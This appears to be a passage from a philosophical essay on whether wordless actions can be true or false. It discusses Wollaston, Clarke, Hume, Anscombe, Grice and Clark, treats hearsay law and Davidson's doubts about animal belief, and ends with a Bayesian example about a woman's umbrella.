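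Tilley argues that Wollaston had this second reading in mind, on which an act has a meaning apart from anyone's intentions. It fits his treatment of the soldiers, whose firing is supposed to be false whatever they thought they were doing. But this reading makes it very hard to say which proposition an act signifies. With a sentence, one can appeal to the conventions of the language or to what the speaker meant, and Tilley notes that this reading excludes both. Clarke compares acts to the clinking of a bell, in which people can hear almost any words they like. He takes the case of a man who breaks a bargain, which Wollaston says is a denial that there was a bargain. Another interpreter might say that the man denies only that he is obliged to keep it, and a third that he denies nothing and affirms the truth that breaking it will save him money.

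Clarke also shows that Wollaston's argument about promises is invalid. Wollaston reasons that an act contrary to a promise must be contrary to the proposition that the promise was made. Clarke imagines a man who is about to break a promise saying "I will do what I promised you I would not". This declaration conflicts with the promise but acknowledges that he made it. If he can say he will break the promise without denying that he made it, he can also break it without denying that he made it.

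A defender of Wollaston could say that an act signifies whatever would have to be so for it to make sense, but the robber's behaviour makes sense on the basis of different propositions at different moments. He spends the money as its owner might, but he got it in a way that only someone who didn't own it would need to. His act would then signify both that the money is his and that it isn't. A person can contradict himself in words, but the robber isn't confused about whose money it is, and neither is anyone who watches him. The umbrella raises a milder form of the same difficulty, because taking it makes sense if it will rain, but also if the woman wants shade or is returning it to a friend. If her belief decides between these, it is the belief that is about the rain, and the act doesn't need to signify a further proposition by itself.

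Clarke thinks actions can reasonably be said to deny truths only in the sense that they may lead observers to false conclusions. He admits that actions often reveal how people see things and what they intend, and he grants them a "signification" in this sense. But different observers draw different conclusions from the same act. When a swindler treats a newcomer with great politeness, the newcomer concludes that he is an honest gentleman, while a more experienced spectator sees at once that he is a rogue. Both conclusions come naturally to those who draw them, and Clarke finds no reason to call one rather than the other the meaning of the act. He makes the same point about Laenas, whose conduct could be taken as a sign that Cicero deserved to die only by someone who did not know the facts. Anyone who knew them would conclude, correctly, that Laenas was an ungrateful villain.

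Appealing to a better-qualified observer does not solve the problem. Tilley rejects a version of the moral theory that appeals to a highly informed person who reasons flawlessly, because such a person would see through the swindler, draw no false conclusion, and so have to judge the swindle innocent. The same problem arises if the theory is only about meaning. A perfect observer of the soldiers would conclude only that they had taken the others for enemies, which is true. No act could be false if its meaning were whatever such an observer would infer from it. Relying on an ordinary observer instead would make the same act true for one bystander and false for another. Neither result gives actions the kind of truth and falsehood that the officer's sentence has.

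The firing is still evidence from which observers learn that the soldiers believe they face an enemy, and that belief is false. This supports the modest form of the reply, that behaviour shows a true or false thought, but not Wollaston's stronger claim that the behaviour is itself true or false.

### Hume on objects that mislead

The best-known criticism of Wollaston is in a footnote to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume calls the theory a "whimsical system" and argues that lifeless objects can mislead people just as actions can. If the tendency to cause false judgments were the essence of immorality, inanimate objects could be immoral, which is absurd. Hume adds that a man who is with his neighbour's wife would be guilty of nothing as long as he closed the windows, since nobody would see him and draw a false conclusion.

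Tilley (2009), in *Physical Objects and Moral Wrongness*, finds that the objection misreads Wollaston in two ways. One, which other scholars had already noticed, is that it assumes he requires an observer. Wollaston holds that an act signifies a falsehood whether or not anyone is there to be misled, so closing the windows makes no difference. Hume may have taken the observer requirement from Clarke, who thought that only the version with an observer was plausible.

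The objection can be repaired by leaving observers out. A wrong clock or an inaccurate map signifies something false, so if signifying a falsehood were the same thing as being morally wrong, clocks and maps could be morally wrong. Tilley replies that Wollaston doesn't equate the two, and claims only that, *among actions*, the wrong ones are necessarily those that signify falsehoods. Tilley compares this to a rule about triangles. A triangle with equal angles must have equal sides, but other figures with equal angles, such as an oblong, need not. Likewise, Wollaston's rule for actions implies nothing about clocks or maps.

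Tilley's defence is convincing, but it protects only the moral theory. Hume's observation that objects can mislead is still a good reason not to equate being false with causing false judgments. A straight stick looks bent in water and might fool a child, but the stick isn't false. The clock and the map differ from the stick because people make and use them to represent the time and the terrain, so each represents something definite even when it is wrong. Firing a musket has no such function. Soldiers fire to stop an enemy, and they would have the same reason to fire if nobody could learn anything from the noise. An umbrella isn't used to represent anything either. A wordless act can be true or false in the way a map is accurate or inaccurate only if something gives it the function of representing.

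### Anscombe on the truth of what people do

Clarke's question does not undermine Anscombe's view, because she does not ask what an act would signify to a spectator. In "Thought and Action in Aristotle" (1965), she expects people to object that calling what someone does "true" or "false" is senseless. She answers that an action, in the relevant sense, is something a person does voluntarily *under a description*. If this is essential to action, she says, then both words apply to actions "strictly and properly", and philosophers should not explain them away as a figure of speech. Pakaluk quotes the main passage from her paper in *The Great Question of Practical Truth, and a Diminutive Answer* (2010).

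She explains what she means by a description in a later paper, *Practical Truth* (1993). A man writes his name on a piece of paper. Asked what for, he says that he is signing a contract to sell his car. He is selling it so that bailiffs cannot take it to pay a fine, which he does not want to pay because he thinks it unjust. Writing his name, selling his car and avoiding the fine are one act under several descriptions, and he intends it under each. By contrast, a falling branch breaks some glasses, which infuriates their owner, who is then rude to his companions and loses a contract he was hoping to make. These events are only a chain of causes and effects, and the branch was not aiming at any of them.

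Anscombe defines practical truth as truth that someone produces by acting on a decision. She argues that people can produce truth in this way. Saying that it is true that someone is signing a contract is equivalent to saying that he is signing it, so if he can bring it about that he signs, he can make it true that he signs. Some people find this outrageous because they think that whatever is true was always true. On their view, if Anscombe is signing a contract today, it was already true ten thousand years ago that she would. She accepts this but denies that it matters. By signing today, she makes it the case that it was true then, and she did not have to do anything ten thousand years ago to bring this about.

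Only some truths made in this way are practical truths in the full sense. Anscombe takes the term from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle compares pursuing and avoiding to affirming and denying. On her interpretation, a decision is sound only if the thinking behind it is true, the desire in it is right, and the desire is for what the thinking describes. When someone acts on a sound decision, the descriptions in his thinking are true of what he does. They may include "paying bills" or "making friends", and the most important is "doing well".

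She thinks that every adult who acts on a decision believes that he is doing well, at least for himself. He need never have chosen doing well as a goal, because wanting it is already part of choosing anything as a means to something else. A clever, wicked man may rob and seduce exactly as he planned, so that what he does turns out as he intended under the descriptions "getting the money" and "seducing her". But he also believes that he is doing well, and he isn't, so his action is false under the description "doing well". The error can also come earlier, as when someone rightly thinks that helping his neighbours is doing well, but wrongly thinks that killing somebody for them is a way of helping. A weak-willed man, by contrast, may know what doing well would be and simply fail to do it, so the fault is in his conduct rather than in his idea of doing well.

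On this view, the action of Clarke's robber does have a false description, as Wollaston wanted, but it is one under which the robber himself acts, rather than "this money is mine". We can learn the more specific descriptions by asking him what he is taking the money for, and he will not say that he is recovering his property.

Anscombe denies practical truth to children and animals. She admits that a dog that bites someone's hand could be said to have made it true that the hand is bleeding, but she thinks this is trivial, because the same could be said of a branch that breaks a teapot. The dog has not deliberated, and it has no view of its biting as a case of doing well that could turn out true or false. She says the same of small children, who do many things but do not yet act on decisions in Aristotle's sense. Her restriction applies to "action" in a narrow sense and leaves open whether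 a dog or a child can have a true or false belief.

### What is true when an action is true

In *Practical Truth in Aristotle*, Sarah Broadie (2016) sees merits in Anscombe's interpretation but questions whether it is a plausible account of what Aristotle meant. Pakaluk rejects it as an account of Aristotle and gives a simpler one. He argues from the wording of the passage that Aristotle calls only affirmations and denials true, as elsewhere in the same book. On this reading, a practical truth is a proposition, such as "Exercise is good", when it guides a person who has the right desire. If Pakaluk is right, Aristotle does not support the claim that actions are true, though Anscombe could still be right about actions.

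Pakaluk also doubts that Anscombe's considered view is that actions are true. Anscombe sometimes writes as if they were, but elsewhere she says that a person's action makes the description of it true. On this interpretation, only the description is true. An objector could accept that and keep premise (2), since a description can be true of something that is not itself true, as "red" is true of a ripe tomato.

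The comparison is slightly unfair to Anscombe, because a tomato does not aim to be red. The description "selling my car" is part of the man's plan, and if the contract turns out to be void, something has gone wrong with what he did, not only with what someone might say about it. Aquinas held that a house is true if it matches the form in its builder's mind, and an action can reasonably be called true in the same sense if it matches what the agent set out to do.

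A belief is true in a different sense from an action. Suppose that the woman takes her umbrella in order to stay dry, and the sun shines all day. Her belief that it would rain was false, but she took the umbrella and stayed dry, so her action was true under both of those descriptions. Now suppose that it does rain, but the umbrella has a hole in it and she gets wet. Her belief was true, but her action was false under the description "keeping myself dry". In each case the belief and the action differ in truth value, so the truth of the action cannot be the truth of the belief.

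Acting and stating are harder to separate when the description of the action mentions the facts. The soldiers would say that they were firing on the enemy, which is false because the others were friends. Anscombe therefore does not need a spectator to explain what Wollaston noticed, that their firing was wrong about something. But relying on a proposition is not the same as stating it. An officer who shouts "Fire on the enemy!" also assumes that the others are enemies, yet his order is neither true nor false. The soldiers who obey him act on the same assumption without saying that the men are enemies.

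If the woman's neighbour notices the hole as she leaves, he can tell her that she isn't going to keep dry with that. He would be disputing the description under which she is acting, though he may fully agree with her about the rain.

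## Signals made without language

Unlike the woman with the umbrella, Clarke's beacon keepers light their fires to tell people something. Many everyday acts resemble theirs. A man nods when a detective asks whether he shot the victim. A traveller asks a farmer the way to the station, and the farmer silently points down the wrong road. A customer puts a bottle of shampoo on a shop counter, and the clerk concludes that he wants to buy it. If the man shot nobody, his nod was a false answer, and most people would say that the farmer told the traveller something false. Such acts cast doubt on premise (2), that utterances are the only things people do that are true or false.

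### Grice's analysis

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives the best-known account of what these acts have in common. It begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin can mean measles, as dark clouds mean rain. Grice calls this kind of meaning natural, and it is never false. Three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake. The conductor also means something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by the spots. Grice calls the meaning of the rings nonnatural. A conductor who rings three times on a half-empty bus therefore signals something false without words.

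Grice considers a causal explanation of nonnatural meaning that he finds in C. L. Stevenson's work. It says that a sign has meaning if a certain attitude tends to produce it and it tends to produce an attitude in others. Grice's counterexample, which resembles the umbrella case, is putting on a tail coat. Many people do this when they expect to go to a dance, and anyone who sees them will conclude that they are going to one. But putting on the coat doesn't have the kind of meaning that the rings have. Stevenson would exclude the coat by requiring that these tendencies come from the sign's use in communication. Grice objects that this is circular, because communication is what needed explaining.

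His own account appeals to the agent's intentions. A person means something by an act, in the cases where she is trying to inform someone, if she intends:

(i) to produce a belief in an audience;

(ii) the audience to recognise that she intends this; and

(iii) this recognition to play a part in producing the belief.

Together these clauses describe a communicative intention. Grice adds clause (ii) to rule out cases like the planted handkerchief, which works only if the detective doesn't notice that someone is trying to make him suspect its owner.

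Clause (iii) deals with people who are open about what they are doing. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. Grice denies that Herod or the child means anything, because openly letting someone know something is not the same as telling them.

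Grice compares showing someone a photograph with showing him a drawing. Suppose a man shows a husband a photograph of his wife with someone who is being too familiar with her. The husband would have become suspicious even if he had found the photograph by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises the man's intention. Now suppose the man draws the same scene instead. The husband learns nothing from the drawing unless he thinks the man is trying to inform him, and not just doodling or making art. Grice concludes that the man means something by showing the drawing, but not by showing the photograph.

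The farmer meets all three conditions. An outstretched arm gives the traveller no reason to take a particular road unless he thinks the farmer is showing him the way. The nod works the same way. The woman who takes her umbrella to keep dry fails clause (i), since she isn't trying to make anyone believe anything. The woman who carries one past her neighbour's window to spoil his barbecue satisfies clause (i) but fails clause (ii), because her trick depends on concealment.

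An act can mean something without being true or false. Grice says that a policeman who stops a car by waving means something, unlike one who stops it by standing in its way. To cover cases like the wave, he broadens clause (i) so that the intended effect can be an action. The wave is neither true nor false, because the policeman is telling the driver to stop, not telling him that something is so. Only signals meant to produce a belief count against premise (2).

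Clause (iii) may be too strict. Suppose the husband asks "Has she been seeing him?" and his friend hands him the photograph without a word. It is hard to deny that the friend has answered yes. Grice could reply that handing over the photograph means yes, while the photograph is the proof. Whether showing a picture tells someone something would then depend on the conversation as well as on whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing.

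### Goods on a counter

In *Pointing and Placing*, a chapter in Kita's collection *Pointing* (2003), the psychologist Herbert Clark recalls putting soap and shampoo on a drugstore counter. The clerk hadn't seen him do it, so when she looked for his purchases, he pointed and said "These two things over here". Clark argues that putting the goods on the counter was as much an act of communication as pointing at them.

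Clark distinguishes pointing, which directs someone's attention to an object, from placing, which moves an object to where that person's attention will be. The two also differ in how the audience works out what the agent has in mind. When a friend asked Clark "Which car is yours?" and he pointed, her question made it clear that he meant a car and not, say, a piece of junk. If he had pointed silently into a wood, she might have wondered whether he meant a squirrel, an oak tree or a hidden bird. Placing an item on a shop counter leaves little of this doubt, even without talk, because customers and clerks share the convention that whatever a customer puts there is something he wants to buy.

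The shampoo is still a weak counterexample to premise (2). If the customer puts down a bottle he already owns to free his hands, and the clerk rings it up, she has misunderstood him, but he has not told her anything false. When he does want to buy the shampoo, putting it on the counter is more like saying "I'll have this, please" than making a statement. *Coordinating with each other in a material world* (Clark, 2005) treats both pointing and placing as directives, which can be as strong as an order or as weak as a hint.

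Several of the examples in that paper are closer to offers or questions than to statements. Clark describes a video recording of two students, whom he calls Ann and Burton, assembling a television stand. Ann finishes with a screwdriver and puts it on the table halfway between them, and Burton picks it up 2.2 seconds later. Clark's paraphrase of her act begins "I hereby cede possession of this screwdriver". On this reading, she is making the screwdriver available, not reporting that it is available. In another study, a man building a Lego model holds up a green block for less than half a second, in effect asking whether it is the right one. His partner answers by going straight on to the next instruction. Offers and questions are not true or false even when people put them into words, so an objector can accept that people also make them silently.

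Other signals in the paper are more like statements. A pianist about to play a duet puts her hands on the keyboard to show her partner that she is ready. If she isn't ready, she has misled him about a matter of fact. Burton's case is less clear. He is still unscrewing his side of the stand while Ann waits to lift it, and she watches him for 12.9 seconds without either of them speaking. Clark says Burton is signalling that he isn't ready, because he knows Ann can see what he is doing and relies on this instead of asking her to wait. But Ann could see that he hadn't finished whether or not he wanted her to, so by Grice's third clause he means nothing by it. Clark counts as signals many acts that Grice would describe only as letting someone know.

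Bonard (2021), in *Meaning and Emotion*, extends Grice's approach from what people intend their behaviour to mean to what they *allow* it to mean. Bonard's main example is spontaneous laughter, which may reveal that someone is embarrassed although she didn't laugh in order to say so. The woman who walks past her neighbour with an umbrella, knowing that he will draw the obvious conclusion, perhaps allows her act to mean that she expects rain. That would bring the act closer to having a meaning, but it would not make it an assertion, because allowing people to draw a conclusion is different from presenting it to them as true.

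### Marking an act as a signal

A communicative intention succeeds only if someone notices it, but wordless signals often look like ordinary actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who bows deeply may be paying his respects, suffering from indigestion or looking for a contact lens.

People can show that an action is a signal by performing it in a way that its ordinary purpose doesn't require. Clark watched a woman arrive late at a lecture in Glasgow and cross behind the speaker on tiptoe, with exaggerated steps. She could have reached her seat by walking normally. By exaggerating her steps, she told the audience that she was trying not to disturb anyone, although Clark notes that she also distracted them from the speaker.

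Two amateur pianists, filmed over two one-hour sessions, used exaggerated hand movements to keep together. In one episode, Edward struck the keys 0.2 seconds before his partner, Jean. He lifted his hands 25 centimetres off the keyboard to call a halt, and she stopped 0.6 seconds later. After another false start, he raised his hands 18 centimetres, and this time they came in together. The successful start is better evidence than the stop that Jean recognised a signal, because when Edward stopped, she could simply have noticed that he was no longer playing. Before the successful start, he raised his hands higher than striking a chord requires, which gave her a reason to look for another purpose.

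People can also say much less when their partner can see what they are doing. In the Lego study, one person told another how to build a model, and in some pairs a screen hid the builder's work from the person giving instructions. Clark compares two builders at the same step. Betty, whose partner could see her, put a blue block in place without a word, while Ben, behind a screen, needed 16 words to keep his partner equally well informed. Clark chose these episodes as illustrations and interpreted them himself, so they do not show how reliably people in general tell signals from ordinary actions.

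The woman could turn her act into a signal, as Edward did. If she caught her neighbour's eye through the window, held up the umbrella, tapped it and looked at the clouds, he would understand that she was warning him about the rain. Almost the same movement meant nothing when she was only getting ready to leave, but now it would be a warning, and if the day stayed dry she would have told him something false.

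### Whether the content comes from words

The objector can reply that wordless signals get their content from language, and he is right about the nod. The detective's question supplies the proposition that the man shot the victim, and the nod only affirms it. If the detective had asked "Are you innocent?", the same nod would have meant nearly the opposite. The farmer's gesture also depends on the traveller's question, although the farmer's arm shows the direction.

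This does not save premise (2) as it stands. The word "yes" also gets its proposition from a question, and nobody doubts that "yes" can be a false answer. If the nod is false for the same reason, then something other than a use of words is false. The objector must instead say that only utterances *and acts that stand in for them* are true or false.

An improvised mime is harder to describe as a stand-in. Suppose a swimmer comes out of the sea and meets a stranger who doesn't share a language with her. She points at the water, holds a flat hand above her head like a fin and snaps her jaws. He understands and stays on the beach. Her performance satisfies Grice's three clauses, since the stranger would have no reason to stay out of the water if he thought she was playing a game. Nobody had asked her anything, and holding a hand above one's head has no conventional meaning. Her hand resembles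 a fin, and her pointing shows where the danger is. Clark's chapter in Kita's collection calls depicting by resemblance "demonstrating", as when someone draws the shape of a pear in the air. If the swimmer made up the shark to keep the beach to herself, she has given a false warning.

The mime can be false even if, as the objector might say, it is vague. It could mean that there is a shark in the water now, that the swimmer has just seen one, or that sharks come to this beach. If no shark has ever been near the place, all of these are false, so the mime was false whichever she meant. If a shark was there last week and has since left, there may be no definite answer. The same would be true if she had made an utterance by shouting "Shark!"

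He might also say that only people with a language can form intentions as complicated as the swimmer's. That may be true, but it would show only that a person needs language to think of such a mime. It would not show that the mime takes its content from a sentence, and the swimmer and the stranger share no sentence.

In the introduction to the same collection, Kita reports that babies begin to point several weeks before they say their first word. Kita also summarises a study by Susan Goldin-Meadow and Cynthia Butcher of children who can say only one word at a time. These children start to say a word for one thing while pointing at another, and the age at which they start is a good predictor of when they will put two words together. They can apparently combine two ideas in a single message before they can do so in speech alone. This does not show that infants make assertions without words.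 Kita notes that someone who points at an object may only be picking it out, or may also be indicating that it is there. The pointing would express something true or false only in the second case.

Finally, the objector could use "utterance" more broadly, as Grice does, for anything that might have nonnatural meaning, with or without words. Premise (2) would then be that signals are the only things people do that are true or false. This is much more plausible, and it still excludes the ordinary act of taking an umbrella. But the argument would then show only that wordless behaviour never expresses a proposition when it isn't a signal.

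### Lying without words

If wordless signals can be false, it should be possible to lie with them. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the example of a man who packs his bags to make others think he is leaving. If he stays at home, he has deceived them, but arguably he has not lied. The deception works only if they think he is packing for the usual reason, so he has to hide his intention, as the person with the handkerchief does. The farmer's deception instead depends on the traveller recognising that the farmer means to answer his question, and it is natural to say that the farmer has lied.

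If lying requires *saying* something one believes to be false, the farmer did not lie, because he used no words. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn defines lying in terms of commitment instead, and he allows that people can lie with pictures. His approach seems to handle Grice's two pictures better than Grice's own analysis does. If the man who shows the husband a drawing has invented the scene, he has lied, and Grice can agree that he meant something false. If he instead hands over a faked photograph, then by clause (iii) he means nothing by it, since the husband would have believed the photograph wherever he found it. But "I only showed you a picture" would be a weak defence. If the man presented the photograph as a genuine record, he arguably committed himself to its being one, and so he lied. If he had left it for the husband to find, he would have deceived him without lying.

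Accusations of lying can also serve as a test of what someone has asserted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an advertiser who tells customers that Miracle Cream reversed hair loss in Bob, Mike and Fred. Whether he is also asserting that it will work for them seems to depend on whether they could call him a liar if he didn't believe it would. By this test, the man with the packed bags did not assert that he was leaving, because he can truthfully say that he never told anyone so. The test is less useful in disputed cases, since someone who doubts that a wordless act can be an assertion will also doubt that it can be a lie. A commitment-based account avoids this circularity only if it can explain, without mentioning assertion or lying, when an act commits the agent to something.

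### The nod and the captain in court

*Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, counts wordless conduct as a statement only if the person intended it as an assertion. This intention is much like Grice's communicative intention. Suppose that someone else is on trial for the shooting, and his lawyer wants to use the nod to prove that the man who nodded did it. The nod is a statement, so the hearsay rule excludes it unless an exception applies. The voyage of Baron Parke's sea captain is not hearsay, because he wasn't trying to tell anyone that the ship was sound.

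The two cases support the drafting committee's view that sincerity is less of a worry when nobody is asserting anything. The man who nodded may have been protecting a friend, while the captain may have overlooked a rotten plank but is unlikely to have been pretending. The committee added that the weight of such evidence depends heavily on the person's motives and on whether he relied on his belief. By this measure the captain's conduct is excellent evidence, since he trusted the ship with his family's lives.

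The English case *Wright v. Tatham* concerned a will, and a law review article reproduced on the blog *grice v grice* (2015) traces it from the Lancaster assizes of 1830 to the House of Lords in 1838. One side offered letters written to the dead man as evidence that he had been mentally competent. A cousin in Virginia had sent him family news, and a vicar had asked him to have his attorney settle a dispute with the township. Neither had written that he was of sound mind, but they would hardly have sent such letters to someone they thought was not. The Lords refused to admit the letters. Baron Parke's captain illustrates the same reasoning, because a lawyer who relies on the voyage is asking the court to trust the captain's opinion of the ship when nobody can ask him how he reached it.

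Both approaches accept that the captain's voyage expressed what he believed, but they differ on whether the hearsay rule should exclude it. If the rule is meant to protect juries from untested opinions, it should exclude the voyage, because the captain's belief could be just as wrong when he acts on it as when he states it. If the rule is meant mainly to protect juries from people who say what they don't believe, the voyage is much safer evidence than a statement.

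The federal distinction also differs from the distinction between words and other behaviour. In *United States v. Zenni*, the prosecution relied on telephone calls from people who wanted to place bets. The calls were evidence that the callers believed the premises were used for bookmaking, but the callers were not trying to tell anyone so, and the court held that the calls were not hearsay. The federal distinction therefore groups the callers' words with the captain's voyage, and a nod with a sentence.

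American judges have not always followed the rule. Capra, a law professor writing for the Federal Judicial Center, lists implied assertions among the points on which court decisions conflict with the text of the rules, the committee's notes or both. Part of the difficulty may be that the rule never defines "assertion". Lloret complains that courts and legal scholars have paid the concept relatively little attention. For doubtful cases, the committee put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the person intended an assertion, so the evidence is admitted if the intention is unclear.

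Kant's man with the packed bags fits this scheme badly. Suppose he packs in front of his neighbours to give himself an alibi, and his lawyer later offers the packing as evidence that he left town. Because he concealed his purpose, he told the neighbours nothing on Grice's analysis, and he made no statement on a strict reading of the rule. But he is fabricating evidence, so the committee's main reason for trusting conduct that asserts nothing doesn't apply to him. A court could call his packing an assertion because he meant people to draw a conclusion from it, but it would then have to say the same of planting a handkerchief. The alternative is to admit the packing and let the jury consider why he did it. This is possible under the Federal Rules of Evidence, since the committee accepted that evidence of any kind can be fabricated.

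## How definite a belief silent behaviour can show

According to the modest form of the reply, the sea captain and the woman with the umbrella show beliefs that are true or false, although neither is trying to communicate. Anyone who accepts this should be able to say what those beliefs are. A dry day would prove the woman wrong if she thought it would rain, but not if she thought only that it might.

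Critics doubt that behaviour can settle exactly what an agent believes. A belief represents things in a particular way, and behaviour may not reveal which way. People also act on their desires, so the same act can come from many combinations of belief and desire.

### The dog at the foot of the oak

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, scratches at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they could well be right. If they are, the dog has shown a false belief without using words.

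In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson questions whether the dog has any such belief. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, and perhaps also the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as before. A person could easily believe one of these things without the others. If nothing distinguishes these beliefs in the dog's case, Davidson doubts that the observers have identified a belief at all.

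Davidson's doubt depends on a peculiarity of belief reports. A speaker can usually replace one name or description of a thing with another without making a true sentence false. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, any cat that climbs the oak climbs the oldest tree in sight. Belief reports are an exception. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, discusses someone who agrees that Cicero was bald but denies that Tully was, because he doesn't know that both names belong to the same Roman. It would be misleading, and most people would say false, to report that he believes Tully was bald. What someone believes therefore seems to depend on both which thing the belief is about and how the person thinks of it. Davidson uses this as a test. If a report that the dog "thinks" something stays true however we describe the tree, he questions whether "thinks" ascribes a belief with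 propositional content.

One way to avoid the test is to say that the dog thinks, *of that oak*, that the cat went up it. The observer then uses the word "oak" to pick out the tree, without claiming that the dog thinks of it as an oak. *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) makes a related distinction. Some reports are meant to reproduce the believer's own way of thinking, in terms she would accept if she knew the language. Others state what she in fact believes, whether or not she knows she believes it.

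Davidson answers that the dog would still have to think of the tree in *some* way, and he asks what way would suit a dog. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson gives no fixed list of such beliefs, but he sees no reason to say that a creature with few of them has a belief about a tree. He thinks anyone who tries to spell out the beliefs the dog would need will soon reach some that nobody would know how to detect in a dog.

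### Whether an indefinite belief is still true or false

Davidson admits that these considerations do not prove that thought requires language. He argues separately that a believer must have the idea of being mistaken, which bears on who can be answerable for a belief. Roskies thinks the appeal to definiteness achieves even less than he supposes. As she reconstructs it, the argument is that propositional attitudes require language because both have definite content. This doesn't follow unless *only* language has definite content. She also questions whether all human beliefs have it.

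The woman's belief about the rain probably doesn't settle whether she was right if only a few drops fall at midnight. She may never have considered how much rain would count, or by what hour. Saying "It will rain" would not have settled this either. But she was clearly right if it pours at noon, and clearly wrong if the whole county stays dry for a week. A belief can be indefinite and still have content, provided that some situations would make it true and others would make it false.

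The dog's belief meets this condition. The cat is in the maple, so the dog is wrong whether an observer says it thinks the cat is up the oak, up that tree, or just up there. The swimmer's mime of a shark could be vague and still false in the same way.

Some of Davidson's questions also have answers. Nothing the dog does depends on the age of trees, so there is no reason to suppose it thinks of the oak as the oldest. But its behaviour could help to show whether it thinks of the oak as the tree the cat climbed last time. If the dog loses sight of the cat during the next chase and runs straight to the oak, it probably remembers the cat climbing it. Behaviour can show how an agent thinks of a thing when thinking of it differently would lead the agent to act differently.

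Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, adapts the fable of the dog who sees its own reflection while carrying a piece of meat across a stream. His dog has a routine for carrying two things. It drops the one in its mouth, fetches the other, puts them together and picks up both. Now it drops the meat on the plank it is crossing so that it can fetch the meat it sees below. There is only one piece of meat, but the dog plans to leave it in one place and collect it from another. Richard explains this by the dog's two kinds of contact with the meat, through its eyes and through its mouth, which he calls "epistemic liaisons". They play the same role for the dog as the names "Cicero" and "Tully" play for the confused speaker. If he is right, a creature can think of one thing in two ways without words for it, and the chasing dog can think of the oak through seeing and smelling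 it without knowing that trees need water.

Davidson could object that keeping track of something is not yet thinking about it. He describes an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and watches one follow an aeroplane. Lacking a better explanation, the observer concludes that the missile wants to destroy the aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson says the observer might be justified but would be mistaken. He accepts that dogs differ from missiles in the range of things they do, so the dispute is over how wide that range must be to show thought. More observation of dogs may not settle it. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, trace the debate about animal belief mainly to disagreement about what a belief is.

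The woman is an easier case, because she has all the general beliefs that Davidson requires. But her silence may still leave it unclear which beliefs she is acting on. Suppose that today is the mayor's birthday and she doesn't know it. She believes that it will rain today, but not that it will rain on the mayor's birthday. Taking an umbrella is compatible with either belief. If she were in charge of the mayor's garden party, however, only the belief that it will rain on the mayor's birthday would lead her to order a marquee. An observer who knows enough about her plans can sometimes tell which belief she is acting on without asking her.

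### One act and many reasons for it

An observer who sets aside the problem of names and descriptions still has to allow for what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that, on Davidson's theory of action, the reason for an action pairs a belief with a desire or similar attitude. Several such pairs could explain why the woman has an umbrella. She may expect rain and want to keep dry, or she may want shade or be returning the umbrella to a friend.

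An agent can also have a belief and not act on it. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog that wants food and believes that there is a meaty bone in the next room. The dog may well come to want to go there, but it may not if it also believes that it would get a severe shock. An observer who sees it lying still cannot conclude that it doesn't know about the bone.

How serious this is depends partly on what beliefs are. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough, assuming it is rational. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's view that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences". Suppose two combinations of belief and desire predicted everything the woman would ever do, including what she would say, equally well. A strict interpretationist would say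 there was no further fact about which combination was hers. Someone who takes beliefs to be internal states could say there was such a fact, but nobody could discover it from her behaviour. Both would tell an observer who has seen only one act to look for more, since most rival explanations predict different behaviour later in the day.

### The umbrella in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference another act can make. Suppose the neighbour knows that the woman expects rain on 300 of every 1,000 mornings. Before he sees her, he should give a probability of 0.3 to her expecting rain today. This is his *prior* probability. He also knows that she takes an umbrella with probability 0.9 if she expects rain and 0.1 if she doesn't. In 1,000 mornings, she therefore takes it on 270 of the 300 when she expects rain and on 70 of the other 700. She expects rain on 270 of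 the 340 mornings when she takes an umbrella, so once the neighbour sees it, his probability should rise to 270/340, or about 0.79. This is his *posterior* probability, and Bayes' rule is the rule for getting to it from the prior.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that she is on her way to return the umbrella to a friend, and that this chance doesn't depend on the weather. On that errand, she takes the umbrella with probability 0.95 whether or not she expects rain. Her chance of taking it when she expects rain is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. When she doesn't expect rain, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, nearly three times what it was without the errand. The umbrella is therefore much weaker evidence of her belief, and the posterior drops to 0.59.

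Then the neighbour notices that she is wearing rubber boots. Whatever her errand, she puts them on with probability 0.5 if she expects rain and 0.05 if she doesn't. Because boots are ten times as likely if she expects rain, the posterior probability that she does rises to 0.94.

| What the neighbour takes into account | Mornings in 1,000 when she expects rain | Mornings in 1,000 when she does not | Probability that she expects rain |
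|---|---|---|---|
| Her habits alone | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| The umbrella | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |
| The umbrella and the possible errand | 273 | 189 | 0.59 |
| The umbrella, the possible errand and the boots | about 137 | about 9 | 0.94 |

The neighbour learns about her purpose as well as her belief from the boots, although she is no more likely to wear them when she visits her friend. When he has seen only the umbrella, the probability that she is returning it is 0.41. Seeing the boots lowers this to 0.24, because they make it more likely that she expects rain, which is enough to explain the umbrella.

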